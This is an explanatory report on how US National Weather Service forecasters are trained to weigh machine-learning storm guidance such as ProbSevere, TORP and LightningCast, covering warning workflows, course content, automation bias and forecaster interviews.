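# Training weather forecasters to use machine-learning guidance in storm and flash-flood warnings

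## What guidance do warning forecasters get, and what does using it appropriately mean?

The National Weather Service (NWS), part of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issues the official warnings for tornadoes, severe thunderstorms and flash floods in the United States. Its forecasters base their decisions mainly on radar, satellite images and reports from people on the ground. They now also see machine-learning products that estimate the chance of hail, damaging wind, a tornado or lightning over the next hour or so. These products are guidance, which means any model output or tool a forecaster may consult; the forecaster issues the warning and is responsible for it. Training on guidance has to cover what a product computes, when it goes wrong, and how much weight it deserves against the forecaster's own reading of a storm. Weighing guidance is harder to teach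 than the other two, and it depends a good deal on how forecasters make warning decisions.

### How an office issues a warning

The Storm Prediction Center, a national office, looks for atmospheric conditions that could produce severe weather and publishes daily outlooks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes*. Local weather forecast offices issue the warnings for particular storms. In most cases one person there, the warning meteorologist, decides whether to warn, and some offices add a warning assistant who can keep the log. The most severe product, a "tornado emergency", is the headline for a tornado that threatens catastrophic damage. It must be a team decision, and the shift leader must agree to it.

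That rule comes from the National Weather Service's *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification* (2023), which also sets the criteria for warnings. An office should issue a severe thunderstorm warning when radar, satellite or reliable reports indicate gusts of at least 50 knots (58 mph) or hail at least one inch across. A tornado warning requires radar indication or reliable reports of an existing or developing tornado. Severe thunderstorm warnings last 30 to 60 minutes, and tornado warnings 15 to 45. The forecaster must also choose a source for the warning from a fixed list: radar, trained spotters, law enforcement, emergency management, broadcast media or the public. The list doesn't include models, so a forecaster persuaded to warn by a machine-learning probability would presumably still mark the warning "radar indicated".

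Flash flood warnings have no national numeric threshold like the 58 mph wind or one-inch hail used for severe thunderstorms. According to the National Weather Service's *Impact-Based Warnings*, offices warn when water is rising quickly over usually dry ground, or is about to, and threatens lives and property. A damage-threat tag on the warning determines whether it also goes out as an alert to mobile phones. Forecasters therefore have to judge the likely effect on a place as well as the amount of rain.

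The time pressure is easiest to see in the National Weather Service's *Storm-Based Warning Fundamentals*, a set of lessons for new warning forecasters. Forecasters first screen the storms in their area, rank them and analyse the ones that matter. Before opening WarnGen, the software that produces the warning, they should know which warning they want, what hail size and wind speed to put in it, and which tags to apply. They then mark the storm on the radar image and track its motion over the last few frames. The software projects that motion forward in a straight line and proposes a polygon, which the forecaster trims or widens because few storms travel straight. The forecaster then selects the source and hazards, checks the text and sends the warning. The whole sequence has ten steps, and the goal is to finish in under two minutes. Adjusting the polygon accounts for most of the time that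 newer forecasters lose.

Two minutes is too short to puzzle over a probability, so guidance has to help earlier, while the forecaster is deciding which of perhaps a dozen storms to look at and what each one is doing. At that stage the forecaster also has a great deal of other information to look at. The University of Oklahoma counts about 160 WSR-88D radars in the national network, and 135 products and tools in operation at the NWS from Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor (MRMS), a system that merges the radars' data. The raw data can also drop out. On 28 April 2026 the operational radar near Norman, Oklahoma, had technical problems, and forecasters there used a research radar for their warning decisions.

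### Three kinds of guidance

Statistical guidance is the oldest kind. The standard example is model output statistics, which uses regression to correct the forecasts of a physics-based weather model. Developers fit an equation relating years of the model's past forecasts for one station to what the station measured. If the model has usually been three degrees too warm at a valley airport on clear winter nights, the equation subtracts three degrees on the next such night. Anyone can read the coefficients to see how the equation made the correction.

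Decision-tree machine learning uses chains of yes-or-no tests instead of a regression equation. A tree might test whether rotation in a storm exceeds some value, then whether the winds converge strongly enough, and continue until it reaches a probability. One tree is crude, so a random forest builds many, each from a random portion of the data, and averages their results. Trees can pick up combinations that a simple regression misses. For example, a given amount of rotation may matter more in one kind of storm than in another. People still choose the input measurements, and a forecaster can often find them on the radar display.

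Deep learning removes the need for most of those choices. The network takes the image itself as input, so developers don't have to define features such as a "bubbling cloud top" in advance. Training adjusts the weights in the network's many layers until its output matches what happened. However, a forecaster who doubts a particular probability has no short list of inputs to check it against.

Machine learning is also used to forecast days ahead. NOAA put AI-driven global forecast models into operation in December 2025, alongside its physics-based ones, according to *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*, a report by CBS News. The products for storms already on the radar are smaller and more specialised.

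### ProbSevere, TORP and LightningCast

ProbSevere v3 is a set of four machine-learning models that estimate, for each storm in the contiguous United States, the probability of severe hail, severe wind, a tornado, or any of the three. The models combine radar, satellite, lightning and environmental data. They became operational at NOAA in August 2025, according to the *ProbSevere v3* product page of the Cooperative Institute for Meteorological Satellite Studies (CIMSS) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Their hail and wind thresholds, one inch and 50 knots, match the NWS warning criteria, so the hail and wind probabilities are for the same events that forecasters warn for.

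The Tornado Probability Algorithm (TORP) is a random forest that uses data from a single radar to assign a tornado probability to each area of rotation it finds. It is meant to draw forecasters' attention to strengthening rotation and help them decide whether to issue a tornado warning, a narrower purpose than ProbSevere's. Developers built it as a possible replacement for the radar network's existing tornado detection algorithm, and *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* (2023) reports that it performs far better than that older tool.

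TORP's status is less settled than ProbSevere's. In May 2024, forecasters at the Hazardous Weather Testbed, where they try out new tools without issuing official warnings, still called it experimental in notes published by NOAA's National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL, 2024). *AI Tools*, a later brochure from CIWRO, the University of Oklahoma institute that developed TORP, describes TORP's probabilities as available to NWS forecasters in real time and as having influenced warning decisions. This is the developer's own account, and it does not call TORP operational. It is unclear whether TORP has since replaced the older algorithm.

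LightningCast is a deep-learning model that takes four channels of imagery from NOAA's GOES weather satellites and estimates, for every pixel, the probability of at least one lightning flash in the next 60 minutes. In the examples presented in *NOAA's ProbSevere LightningCast* (Cintineo, Pavolonis and colleagues, 2024), the 25% probability contour appeared 10 to 45 minutes before the first flash. Lightning is not a criterion for a severe thunderstorm warning, so forecasters mainly use LightningCast to spot storms before radar shows much and to advise airports, stadiums and outdoor events.

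LightningCast has been slow to become operational. Cintineo and colleagues gave 30 September 2024 as the date for the first phase. CIMSS's *Satellite-based AI products in Northern Plains convection* moved the expected date to early 2025, and in June 2025 NOAA (2025) still described the product as experimental, with operations planned for 2026. NOAA's *NCCF Product Upgrade 1.26-3.2 products* (2026), a notice of 2 June 2026, scheduled the move from research to operations for a window from 27 May to 3 June. The notice does not confirm that the move was completed, but LightningCast has very probably been operational since early June 2026. This is version 1, which uses only satellite data. Version 2, which adds a radar input, was still under evaluation at the testbed in May 2026, according to CIMSS's *LightningCast v1 vs v2* (2026).

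The three do not estimate flash-flood risk. Forecasters can use the rainfall products in MRMS for that and, in research, systems such as WoFSCast, a machine-learning emulator of a storm-scale forecast model. CIWRO presents WoFSCast as useful for flash flooding and other hazards.

### One storm, four endings

Suppose a supercell, a thunderstorm with a lasting, rotating updraft, is moving towards a town. The forecaster has already issued a severe thunderstorm warning for hail. On the velocity display, which shows wind towards and away from the radar, she sees broad rotation that has not tightened. On that evidence, she would wait to issue a tornado warning. Then the storm's tornado probability jumps from 20% to 65%, and her office treats any probability above 50% as a sign of a tornado.

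The forecaster follows the product and issues a tornado warning, and nine minutes later a tornado touches down. If she had relied on her own reading, the town would have had no tornado warning. Following the product was appropriate reliance, which means following guidance when it is more likely to be right than one's own judgement and setting it aside when it is not.

In another version of that evening, the jump comes from poor velocity data. She still issues the warning, but no tornado forms. This is over-reliance, which means following guidance that is wrong. The town takes shelter unnecessarily, and the office has one more false alarm.

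In a third version, she trusts the velocity display over the number and holds off on a warning, but a tornado occurs. Her decision is an override, the term for any decision that departs from what the guidance points to. It is also under-reliance, because the guidance was right. In the last version, she makes a good override. She notices that the velocity data around the rotation look noisy and holds off, and the storm passes with nothing worse than hail.

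Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated cue instead of checking other available evidence. In the first version, the forecaster might have warned on the 65% without opening the velocity display. The warning would still have verified, and nobody reviewing the event would have found fault with it. The habit would have become apparent only on the evening of the bad data. Low probabilities can also lead to automation bias, as when a forecaster sees 10% beside a storm and does not look at it again. One forecaster in the 2024 testbed notes did not make this mistake. TORP showed only a single, low probability that evening, but the forecaster wrote that the near-term threat was increasing, based on the storm's environment.

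The four endings simplify real warnings in two ways. First, they use a single cutoff. Someone has to decide how high a probability must be to count as guidance to warn, and the office in the story chose 50%. Cintineo and colleagues showed a January 2024 tornado for which ProbSevere's tornado probability had peaked at about 40%. A forecaster who warned on that storm would have overridden the product under a 50% cutoff, but she would have followed it under a 30% cutoff by doing the same thing.

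Luck also makes it impossible to grade a forecaster's reliance from one storm. If a 65% tornado probability is well calibrated, tornadoes occur in about 65 of every 100 such cases. A forecaster who warned on all 100 would have issued about 35 false alarms, yet may have made the best decision every time. Over-reliance in a single storm is visible only in hindsight, but whether reliance was appropriate depends on the odds at the time of the decision. Judging it requires many storms and some record of what the forecaster would have done without the product.

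### Why "trust it more" and "trust it less" both fail as goals

A trainer who believes that forecasters neglect TORP may try to raise their trust in it. The developers' own test gives an idea of the effect. At a 50% threshold, TORP detected 57% of the tornadic cases, and half of its alarms were false. For every 100 tornadic cases, a forecaster who always followed TORP would catch 57, miss 43, and raise about 57 false alarms. A forecaster who ignored TORP would avoid any false alarms that it alone would have caused, but would miss any of the 57 cases she could not have found herself. The cases are radar data points matched to storm reports, so these figures do not carry straight over to warnings.

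The storms that matter are those on which the product and the forecaster disagree. In a hypothetical set of 100 such storms, the product is right on 60 and the forecaster on 40. A forecaster who follows the product half the time, with no sense of when it is likely to be right, is correct on 50. A course that persuades her to follow it 70% of the time raises that to 54, because she gains 12 storms on which the product was right and loses 8 on which she was. A course that persuades her to follow it less often has the opposite effect. If she instead learns to tell the cases apart well enough to follow the product on 50 of the 60 storms it gets right and override it on 30 of the 40 it gets wrong, she is correct on 80. She then follows the product 60% of the time, compared with 50% before training and 70% after the first course, so her overall level of trust has changed little.

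Advice to trust a product more can be sound. If the forecaster could not tell when the product was right, she would do best to follow it every time, which would give her 60 correct decisions. By the same arithmetic, she should trust a product less if it is wrong in most disagreements. But such advice holds only while those proportions hold, and they vary by place and forecaster. TORP performs much worse in the western United States, so a level of trust that suits an office in Oklahoma would be too high for one in Nevada. An expert at reading velocity data will be right in more of the disagreements than a newcomer will.

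The products also change. On 29 April 2026, thick cloud covered the Dallas–Fort Worth area, and version 1 of LightningCast, whose input shows only the cloud tops, kept its probabilities low until convection began to push through. CIMSS found that version 2, which has radar input, gave 17 more minutes of lead time on the first flashes in one area of storms and 5 more in another. Forecasters who have learned to discount low LightningCast probabilities under thick cloud are right to do so with version 1, but if version 2 replaces it, the same habit could become under-reliance where radar coverage is good.

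## Who trains National Weather Service forecasters, and what do the lessons teach about machine learning?

Forecasters have to revise their habits whenever a product changes, and most of their formal warning training comes from a single group in Norman, Oklahoma. This group was the Warning Decision Training Division (WDTD) until 2026, when the NWS merged it into a new Operations Training Unit, according to the University of Oklahoma's *Operations Training Unit* (2026). Many course pages still use the old name. Federal instructors run the courses with staff from CIWRO, the university institute that developed TORP. They write lessons for all 122 forecast offices and have trained 455 newly hired forecasters since 2021.

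New forecasters first learn to read radar. WDTD teaches ProbSevere in a second course, which most people take a year or two later. The most complete public material on the machine-learning products comes from the universities that built them.

### The first course is about radar

The first course is the Radar & Applications Course (RAC), which forecasters must complete to advance in their careers. It began in 1990 as three and a half weeks of classes in Norman. Since 1997 forecasters have done most of it online from their own offices and travelled to Norman only for a workshop at the end. Before or soon after starting, they also take a separate course of 15 to 20 hours on AWIPS, the workstation software on which they view data and issue warnings. The current outline from the National Weather Service gives these times for RAC itself:

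| Topic | Hours |
|---|---|
| Introduction to the WSR-88D radar | 1 |
| Principles of radar (23 lessons) | 9 |
| Radar products and the algorithms behind them | 10–12 |
| Interpreting radar products | 3 |
| Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor (MRMS) products | 3 |
| Storm structure and evolution | 13 |
| Flash floods | 4.5, plus 3 of drills |
| Warning fundamentals | 11 |
| Humans in the warning process | 1 |
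| Workshop primer | 4 |
| Workshop in Norman | 40 |

The online part takes about 63 to 65 hours. Between 23 and 25 of those hours cover the radar and its products, and 3 cover MRMS, the merged radar data on which ProbSevere depends. No topic is devoted to machine learning. The public outline gives each topic's length and purpose but no lesson titles, so a lesson could touch on it. Judging by older speaker notes, that seems unlikely for two of the longer topics. The eleven lessons in the National Weather Service's *Flash Floods* range from meteorology and hydrology to the polygon and text of a warning. The last eleven in the National Weather Service's *Convective Storm Structure and Evolution* cover subjects such as bow echoes, hail and tornado signatures. None of these 22 titles includes machine learning or ProbSevere.

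This emphasis on radar prepares forecasters for machine-learning guidance in one respect. A forecaster can override a bad tornado probability only if she can see that the velocity data are noisy, and the radar lessons teach her to recognize this. But the lessons don't cover where a particular product tends to go wrong, so she has to examine every disagreement with it from scratch, often while several storms need her attention.

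The flash-flood topic comes closer to the problem of using machine-learning guidance. Forecasters have several estimates of how much rain has fallen. One lesson covers how to choose among them, and another has forecasters compare them with observations. Choosing between an automated estimate and a gauge reading is similar, on a smaller scale, to choosing between a machine-learning probability and a radar image.

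### What the course tests

Each lesson ends with a quiz, with a passing score between 70% and 80%, according to the National Weather Service's *Radar & Applications Course (RAC)*, the slides that introduce the course to students. Forecasters also take two proficiency tests on software. In one, a training officer from the forecaster's own office watches her carry out set tasks in Hazard Services, the program she uses to issue flash flood warnings, and she needs 70% to pass. These tests measure knowledge and operating skill. They show that a forecaster can draw and send a warning, which must be established before asking how well she weighs the evidence for it.

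Forecasters practise judgement at the workshop, where they spend most of the 40 hours working on archived storms that unfold at their original speed, usually in groups of three. They must finish all the online work before attending, because the instructors want to spend the week on harder skills than navigating menus. One class in 2026 had to complete the AWIPS course by 29 July and take the primer in the week of 12 October, just before its workshop, according to the National Weather Service's *RAC AWIPS and Hazard Services*. That left about eleven weeks to fit some 60 hours of lessons around forecasting shifts.

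The workshop also includes presentations on current and future tools, which may well cover machine-learning products. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether students have ProbSevere on their screens during the simulations, or whether instructors ever choose a storm because its ProbSevere probability was misleading. Without such a storm, a student could follow ProbSevere all week and never make a mistake because of it.

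### A routine with no place for the probability

RAC instructors teach a six-step routine for warning decisions called I-SPIDA, which stands for identify, scan, prioritize, interrogate, decide and act. The forecaster first identifies the day's likely hazards from the storm environment. She then scans her area in less than 30 seconds, picks the most urgent storm in less than 15, and examines its radar structure for no more than three or four minutes. The decision should take less than 15 seconds.

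The National Weather Service handout *I-SPIDA Warning Workflow* (2023) recommends MRMS, satellite images and radar loops for the scanning step. It does not mention ProbSevere, although WDTD already had lessons on it in another course. ProbSevere would fit best into scanning and prioritizing, since it draws a coloured outline around each storm that a forecaster can take in at a glance. The handout does not explain what she should do if the outlines rank the storms differently from her own first look.

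The same handout explains a simpler automated number in much more detail. The significant tornado parameter combines five measurements of the air around a storm: instability, resistance to rising air, cloud-base height, wind shear, and the tendency of the inflow to rotate. It divides each measurement by a typical value and multiplies the results, so a single zero makes the whole parameter zero. Instructors warn that if the underlying analysis shows the air near the ground as more stable than it is, the parameter can drop to zero in a dangerous environment. They add that the analysis has a resolution of 40 km, so it can miss local detail, and that forecasters should always look at each measurement separately.

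A forecaster who reads that page learns how the number is calculated, how it fails and what to check when it looks wrong. A lesson on ProbSevere would need to cover the same points, but ProbSevere is harder to explain because a set of decision trees has no formula short enough for a handout.

### The MRMS lessons and the products guide

The lessons on MRMS are the part of RAC most relevant to machine learning. ProbSevere uses MRMS data as input, so errors in that data can affect its probabilities. CIMSS's *NOAA ProbSevere v3 file format description* (2025) classes ProbSevere as a subsystem of MRMS.

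The overview lesson, with notes in the National Weather Service's *Multi-Radar/Multi-Sensor Products*, covers how the Multi-Radar/Multi-Sensor (MRMS) system is built and its limits. MRMS combines scans from many radars into a three-dimensional grid with cells 1 km wide and updates it every two minutes. Merging fills the gaps that a single radar leaves above itself and at long range, but it also smooths small features. The instructors show a storm in which one radar detected a pocket of weak echo, a sign of a strong updraft, that was missing from the merged data. In another example, bad velocity data got through quality control and produced extreme values of wind shear. They note that this error was obvious but others may not be. The data usually reach the forecaster two to three minutes late, or about five at busy times.

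This material would help a forecaster question a ProbSevere value. The tornado model uses shear from MRMS, so a spurious shear value is a reason to doubt a sudden rise in the probability. The lesson does not make that connection, and it mentions ProbSevere only once, to direct students to lessons in the second course. Forecasters take a quiz at the end of each MRMS lesson, but the overview and the lesson on composite reflectivity include no verification figures or practice on a real decision.

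WDTD once had a separate set of MRMS lessons built around decisions, which taught forecasters to rank storms by threat and judge tornado and hail risk with the merged data. Those lessons are no longer supported, according to the National Weather Service's *Multi-Radar/Multi-Sensor (MRMS)*, although most of the content still applies. The I-SPIDA routine now covers some of the same material, but the maintained MRMS lessons are mainly about the products.

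Forecasters can also look up products in an online guide, which they can open from AWIPS during a shift. For most MRMS products, the guide lists inputs, resolution, strengths, limitations and uses. The National Weather Service's entry for *ProbSevere* leaves the sections on inputs, resolution and technical details blank and refers readers to WDTD's lesson or the University of Wisconsin's training page. It would not help a forecaster who has a minute to find out why a probability jumped.

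### The second course

The Warning Operations Course is for forecasters who have finished RAC. Anyone in the NWS may take it, but most participants are in their second or third year, according to the agency. The course has separate tracks on severe weather, flash floods, winter weather and human factors. A training officer in each forecaster's own office guides the forecaster through the tracks.

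WDTD's ProbSevere lessons are in the severe track, which a forecaster reaches a year or more after starting work. The product is on her workstation from the beginning. Her colleagues or training officer may explain it in the meantime, but that varies from office to office.

The severe track took about 26 hours in the fiscal 2024 edition described by the National Weather Service. Four hours covered observing systems and how to combine them quickly, which is where ProbSevere would most naturally fit. Another 45 minutes covered weather models that forecast the next two days. The outline has no lesson titles, and it is unclear how long the ProbSevere lessons are, whether they describe version 3, or whether they include verification.

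Two exercises in the track rely heavily on practice. In a 2.5-hour simulation of a past event, forecasters assess the environment, read the radar and issue warnings, then attend a debriefing. In the Forecast Challenge, they study a day's weather and pick the most likely location and type of severe storms, then attend a mandatory debriefing. The University of Oklahoma says exercises of this kind are scored and come with immediate feedback from experts. But the Challenge is about where storms will form, so a forecaster could do very well in it without having to decide whether a storm's 65% tornado probability is believable.

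Flash floods have a separate track, which in fiscal 2025 had 44 lessons and about 19 hours of material, including 5 optional hours. The National Weather Service allots 3 to 4 hours to forecasting tools and 7 to 8 to warning operations. The track's optional simulation was still in development when the 2025 edition opened. The winter track also has a simulation and a Forecast Challenge, and it includes a lesson on version 4.1 of the National Blend of Models.

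The human-factors track comes closest to covering reliance on automated guidance. It takes about 9 hours, including 90 minutes on how forecasters think when they issue warnings: mental tendencies, decision styles, intuition and how expertise develops. Later lessons teach forecasters to trace a poor outcome back to its causes, and the track ends with a two-hour simulation. Automation bias would fit in the 90 minutes on how forecasters think. The track's description in the National Weather Service's *Warning Operations Course (WOC)* does not mention automated guidance, though individual lessons might.

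### What the universities supply

The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where CIMSS developed ProbSevere and LightningCast, publishes the most detailed material on both. CIMSS's two-page *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025) tells forecasters that the version 3 models are gradient-boosted decision trees and lists the data they use. It also describes four limitations, such as low probabilities for shallow storms with little lightning, and includes a chart comparing the probabilities with outcomes for thousands of storms in 2023.

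Unlike the random forest behind TORP, gradient boosting grows its trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. The output is the sum of these corrections.

The guide is less helpful on how much weight to give the result. It lists increased confidence in warning decisions among the main uses of ProbSevere, and reports whether testbed forecasters said the product had raised their confidence. Like trust, confidence is only useful if it rises when the product is right.

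CIMSS displays the predictor values when a forecaster moves the cursor over a storm in AWIPS. John Cintineo and Scott Lindstrom, two of the people behind the products, present this as a way into the black box, since the forecaster can see which measurements changed when the probability did. This helps, but the display doesn't show how much each value contributed. If lightning, shear and hail size all rose together, the forecaster cannot tell which of them changed the probability.

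Cintineo and Lindstrom (2024) taught a short course, *Using AI to predict convective hazards*, for the American Meteorological Society's satellite committee rather than for Weather Service forecasters. It included a plot that breaks a single ProbSevere probability down into the contribution of each predictor. In their example, radar and lightning measurements raised the probability most, and a weak drop in temperature with height cancelled the effect of rotation higher in the storm. A forecaster who saw this plot would know which reading to check on her own radar display.

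Cintineo and Lindstrom also described LightningCast's weaknesses more fully than most of the forecaster material does. It performs better by day than by night and better from April to October than in winter, and it tends to forecast somewhat too much lightning. The probability threshold that gives the most skilful forecasts rises to 50–60% between November and February, so a forecaster who reacts to 25% in July should wait for a higher number in January. The rest of the course is for people who want to build models. It sets out eight steps, from defining the problem to collecting feedback from users, and participants then work through two coding notebooks, one on which predictors matter most to ProbSevere. Forecasters could skip the notebooks but would benefit from the slides on seasons and predictor contributions.

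Colorado State University hosts shorter sessions for forecasters. They belong to VISIT, a satellite training programme that instructors from Colorado State and Wisconsin run together, and appear on the website of CIRA, Colorado State's counterpart to CIMSS. The ProbSevere session takes 30 minutes live, or forecasters can watch a recording. CIRA lists its objectives as learning the product's inputs and uses, applying it to past cases and seeing validation statistics. The LightningCast session takes 20 minutes, has no prerequisites and, according to CIRA, teaches forecasters how to interpret the percentages and how the developers trained the model. NWS staff can get a certificate for these sessions through the learning system that records their WDTD courses.

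CIRA also offers a longer satellite course, the *Severe Thunderstorm Forecasting Course*, which includes a session on ProbSevere. Instructors last updated the course in 2020, when ProbSevere version 2 was the latest.

Forecasters who take part in testbed experiments also get training from the developers, who prepare briefings on the experimental products. CIMSS posts some of these briefings publicly. Its LightningCast page has a video and slides for the 2025 experiment, and an April 2026 video on a dashboard for the product. Testbed training reaches forecasters early. Those at the 2023 experiment used version 3 of ProbSevere, as planned in NOAA's *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration Proposal* (2023), two years before it became operational. But only a small share of forecasters ever attend an experiment.

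The product's developers wrote most of this material. They know the product's inputs and weaknesses better than anyone, and the Quick Guide lists its limitations frankly. However, they are also presenting their own work, and the ProbSevere session's objectives include describing the product's advantages but do not mention its limits. An independent lesson from WDTD could fill that gap if it drew on cases in which the product misled forecasters.

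### How the materials compare

The table below lists the main lessons and guides on MRMS, ProbSevere and LightningCast. "Not shown" means that the public course pages don't give that information.

| Material | Version | How the product is made | Failure modes | Verification | Practice with feedback | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service, MRMS overview and composite reflectivity lessons | MRMS 12.2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Quiz |
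| National Weather Service, products guide entry on ProbSevere | MRMS 12 | No | No | No | No | No |
| National Weather Service, ProbSevere lessons in the severe track | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| CIMSS, ProbSevere quick guide | ProbSevere 3 | In brief | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CIRA, ProbSevere session | ProbSevere 2 | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Past cases; feedback not shown | Not shown |
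| CIRA, LightningCast session | Not shown | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cintineo and Lindstrom, short course | ProbSevere 3, satellite-only LightningCast | Yes | Some | Yes | Coding only | No |

None of the materials whose content is public both explains how a product fails and gives forecasters practice at spotting the failure. The Quick Guide comes closest on content, but it takes five minutes to read and doesn't test whether a forecaster would recognise a shallow storm with a misleadingly low probability. The workshop and the simulations provide practice, but their public descriptions do not mention the products. An instructor could combine explanation and practice by adding ProbSevere to an existing simulation and choosing a storm on which it did badly. WDTD may already do this in the severe track.

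### Lessons that are older than the products

ProbSevere began as a naive Bayesian classifier, according to the original CIMSS training page. It estimated how likely a storm was to produce severe weather for the first time within the next hour. For each measurement, the model compared how common the observed value was among storms that became severe and among those that did not. It then combined the results as though the measurements were unrelated. Version 3 treats hail, wind and tornadoes separately and takes combinations of measurements into account. A forecaster who learned only the original version would misunderstand what the current probabilities mean.

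The step from version 2 to version 3 is smaller but may matter more in practice, because many current forecasters learned on version 2. In a talk at a Great Lakes workshop, Sieglaff (2023) reported that version 3 had better-calibrated probabilities, with the clearest improvement in environments with moderate instability and moderate wind shear, and in those with strong shear and little instability. He also reported that its tornado probability began to rise earlier in storms that went on to produce tornadoes. Suppose a forecaster had learned with version 2 that the tornado probability usually rose only after she had seen the rotation tighten herself. She might then treat it as confirmation and ignore an early rise. With version 3, an early rise is more likely to be a useful warning, so she would lose lead time by ignoring it.

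The available lessons have been slow to reflect that change. CIRA's ProbSevere session still covers version 2. CIMSS's *Training materials* lists the version 2 module first and labels version 3 experimental. CIMSS's older ProbSevere page now states that version 2 is no longer supported and directs visitors to version 3, but further down it still describes version 2 as operational. The Quick Guide of November 2025 and CIMSS's current version 3 page are up to date, so a forecaster who starts there will learn about the right version.

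It is harder to tell whether WDTD's own lessons cover version 3. Version 3 became operational in August 2025, near the end of fiscal 2025, so that year's severe track was already out. The track could still have covered it in advance, because testbed forecasters had been using it since 2023. In February 2026, WDTD's home page featured new fiscal 2026 editions of the radar, winter and flash-flood courses, but not of the severe track.

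The MRMS lessons describe version 12.2, from late 2022, and the University of Oklahoma has since announced version 12.3. Most of the general advice about smoothing and quality control should hold for both. But the lessons are too old to have covered ProbSevere version 3 as an operational product, and the overview lesson's note referring forecasters to the severe track dates from the same period.

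WDTD publishes lessons on the new features in each major update of the radar system. The National Weather Service's *RDA/RPG Build 24 Training* has two such lessons, and instructors noted that one new product would not appear on forecasters' workstations until an AWIPS update in February 2026. WDTD could follow the same routine for ProbSevere, with a short lesson on each new version covering what changed and which old habits no longer apply.

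Training would also have to reach forecasters who finished their courses long ago. The NWS has historically employed about 2,000 operational meteorologists. The 455 new forecasters trained since 2021 are less than a quarter of that number, so improving RAC alone would miss most of the workforce. Experienced forecasters can take refresher lessons, webinars and simulations, and WDTD runs informal Storm of the Month webinars where forecasters share lessons from recent events. CIMSS has also given talks to the NWS regions. Its version 3 page lists five talks on earlier versions between 2015 and 2018, and one on version 3 in April 2022.

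## What do forecasters say they need to know before they use a new model?

Instructors and developers chose the content of most of these lessons. Between October 2021 and July 2023, social scientists and meteorologists from AI2ES, an institute for trustworthy AI in weather funded by the US National Science Foundation, asked forecasters what they would want to learn. *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account, based on interviews with 16 forecasters who each reviewed a machine-learning product they had never seen before.

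### Twenty attributes, rated twice

The 16 forecasters each came from a different office and had between 1 and 29 years of experience. Five were science and operations officers, who lead training in their offices. Each office has only one, so the sample leans towards people who already think about how to introduce new tools.

Before the interview, each forecaster recalled a recent severe-weather event that had been hard to forecast and, with that event in mind, rated 20 attributes of guidance as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. They rated each attribute twice, once for training on new guidance or getting familiar with it, and once for using it in operations. The table groups the attributes by the setting in which at least half of the forecasters rated them essential. The last row is inferred by elimination, because Cains and colleagues named only the attributes that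 reached half.

| At least half called it essential for | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Training and operations | Comparing the guidance with observations; knowing its failure modes; knowing how it verifies; knowing how it verifies against other guidance; interacting with it in a web tool or in AWIPS; sampling it to see the inputs behind an output; knowing the input variables |
| Training only | Knowing why it works or fails; knowing how it produces its output; knowing what data the developers trained and calibrated it on; examining its predictions for past cases |
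| Operations only | Comparing it with similar guidance for the same time; seeing how it changes over time |
| Neither | Seeing how its output varies across cases; knowing who developed it; knowing the technique; knowing how much each input counts; knowing which information mattered most; having it resemble existing products; having smoothed output |

The seven attributes in the first row mostly help a forecaster check a product against the observed weather, its inputs or its past performance. CIMSS's quick guide to ProbSevere covers several of these attributes.

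Forecasters wanted training to cover both how a product fails and why, but on shift they wanted to know only the failure modes, not the reasons for them. This division makes sense for LightningCast. A forecaster on shift only needs to remember that version 1 is weak under thick cloud. If she learned the reason in training, she can work out which other situations would hide a growing storm from the model.

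The two attributes that forecasters wanted only in operations are about consistency, which Cains and colleagues think forecasters use to decide how confident to be. Consistency can mislead them when products share data. ProbSevere's tornado model and TORP both use radar measurements of rotation, so one patch of bad velocity data could raise both probabilities, and a forecaster might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

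The last row shows that in both settings, fewer than half of the forecasters called it essential to see how much each input contributed to a prediction. This may surprise developers, since researchers have put much work into showing these contributions, as Cintineo and Lindstrom did with their ProbSevere plot. Forecasters did want to sample the inputs themselves. A forecaster can compare a shear value with her own radar display, but she has nothing on her screen to compare a model's weights with.

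### How much of the inner workings?

Forecasters disagreed in the interviews about whether they need to know how a product is built, which the survey results don't show. Forecaster 11 said that knowing how a product is put together is essential to understanding its output. Forecaster 3 would adopt a model as soon as it performed well and, as an operational forecaster, saw no need to know what was in it. Forecaster 7 thought it was critical to know a product's strengths and limitations, "not necessarily how it was derived".

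Some of these differences are about timing. Forecaster 2 wanted to know at first what goes into a model, but said this mattered less after coming to trust the model, unless it was very sensitive to an input such as humidity near the ground. Forecaster 1 wanted the explanation in training before the season and did not expect to consult it on the day of a severe event. Forecaster 9 was happy to learn as much as possible, "but obviously not in a warning scenario". Forecasters can also enjoy learning about a tool without needing all the information to use it. Forecaster 7 enjoyed reading scientific papers about the tools but put limitations first.

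Forecasters 3 and 11 still disagree. The best argument for teaching a model's inner workings is that no list of limitations is complete. Forecaster 5 noticed a high supercell probability behind a leading line of storms, where a supercell would be unusual. A list of known failures would help only if it included that case, but the forecaster said that knowing the inputs would make it possible to check each one and find which had produced the odd value.

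The main argument against teaching forecasters how a model works is that they have little time. Forecaster 12 wanted to know more about what goes into products but said the pace of high-impact events leaves little chance to study them. Forecasters also cannot follow hundreds of decision trees in their heads, however well a lesson explains them.

Knowing the inputs can also make forecasters check less. Forecaster 9 said that a forecaster who knows which parameters a product combines doesn't need to look at all of them separately. This saves time when the data are sound, but it leads to automation bias when they aren't, because the forecaster no longer looks at the parameters that would reveal the error. A lesson on inputs could therefore lead Forecaster 5 to check the underlying data and Forecaster 9 to skip them, so an instructor would have to teach the habit of checking along with the list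 of inputs.

At least half of the forecasters rated the input variables essential in both settings, while fewer than half said the same of the technique in either. A reasonable compromise could be a course that requires everyone to learn the inputs and failure modes but makes learning the technique optional.

### What happened to the trust ratings

Each interview lasted about an hour and a half. Nine forecasters reviewed a deep-learning model that estimates whether a storm will be a supercell, part of a line of storms or disorganised. The other seven reviewed a random forest that estimates the probability of severe hail. Both models forecast up to 36 hours ahead.

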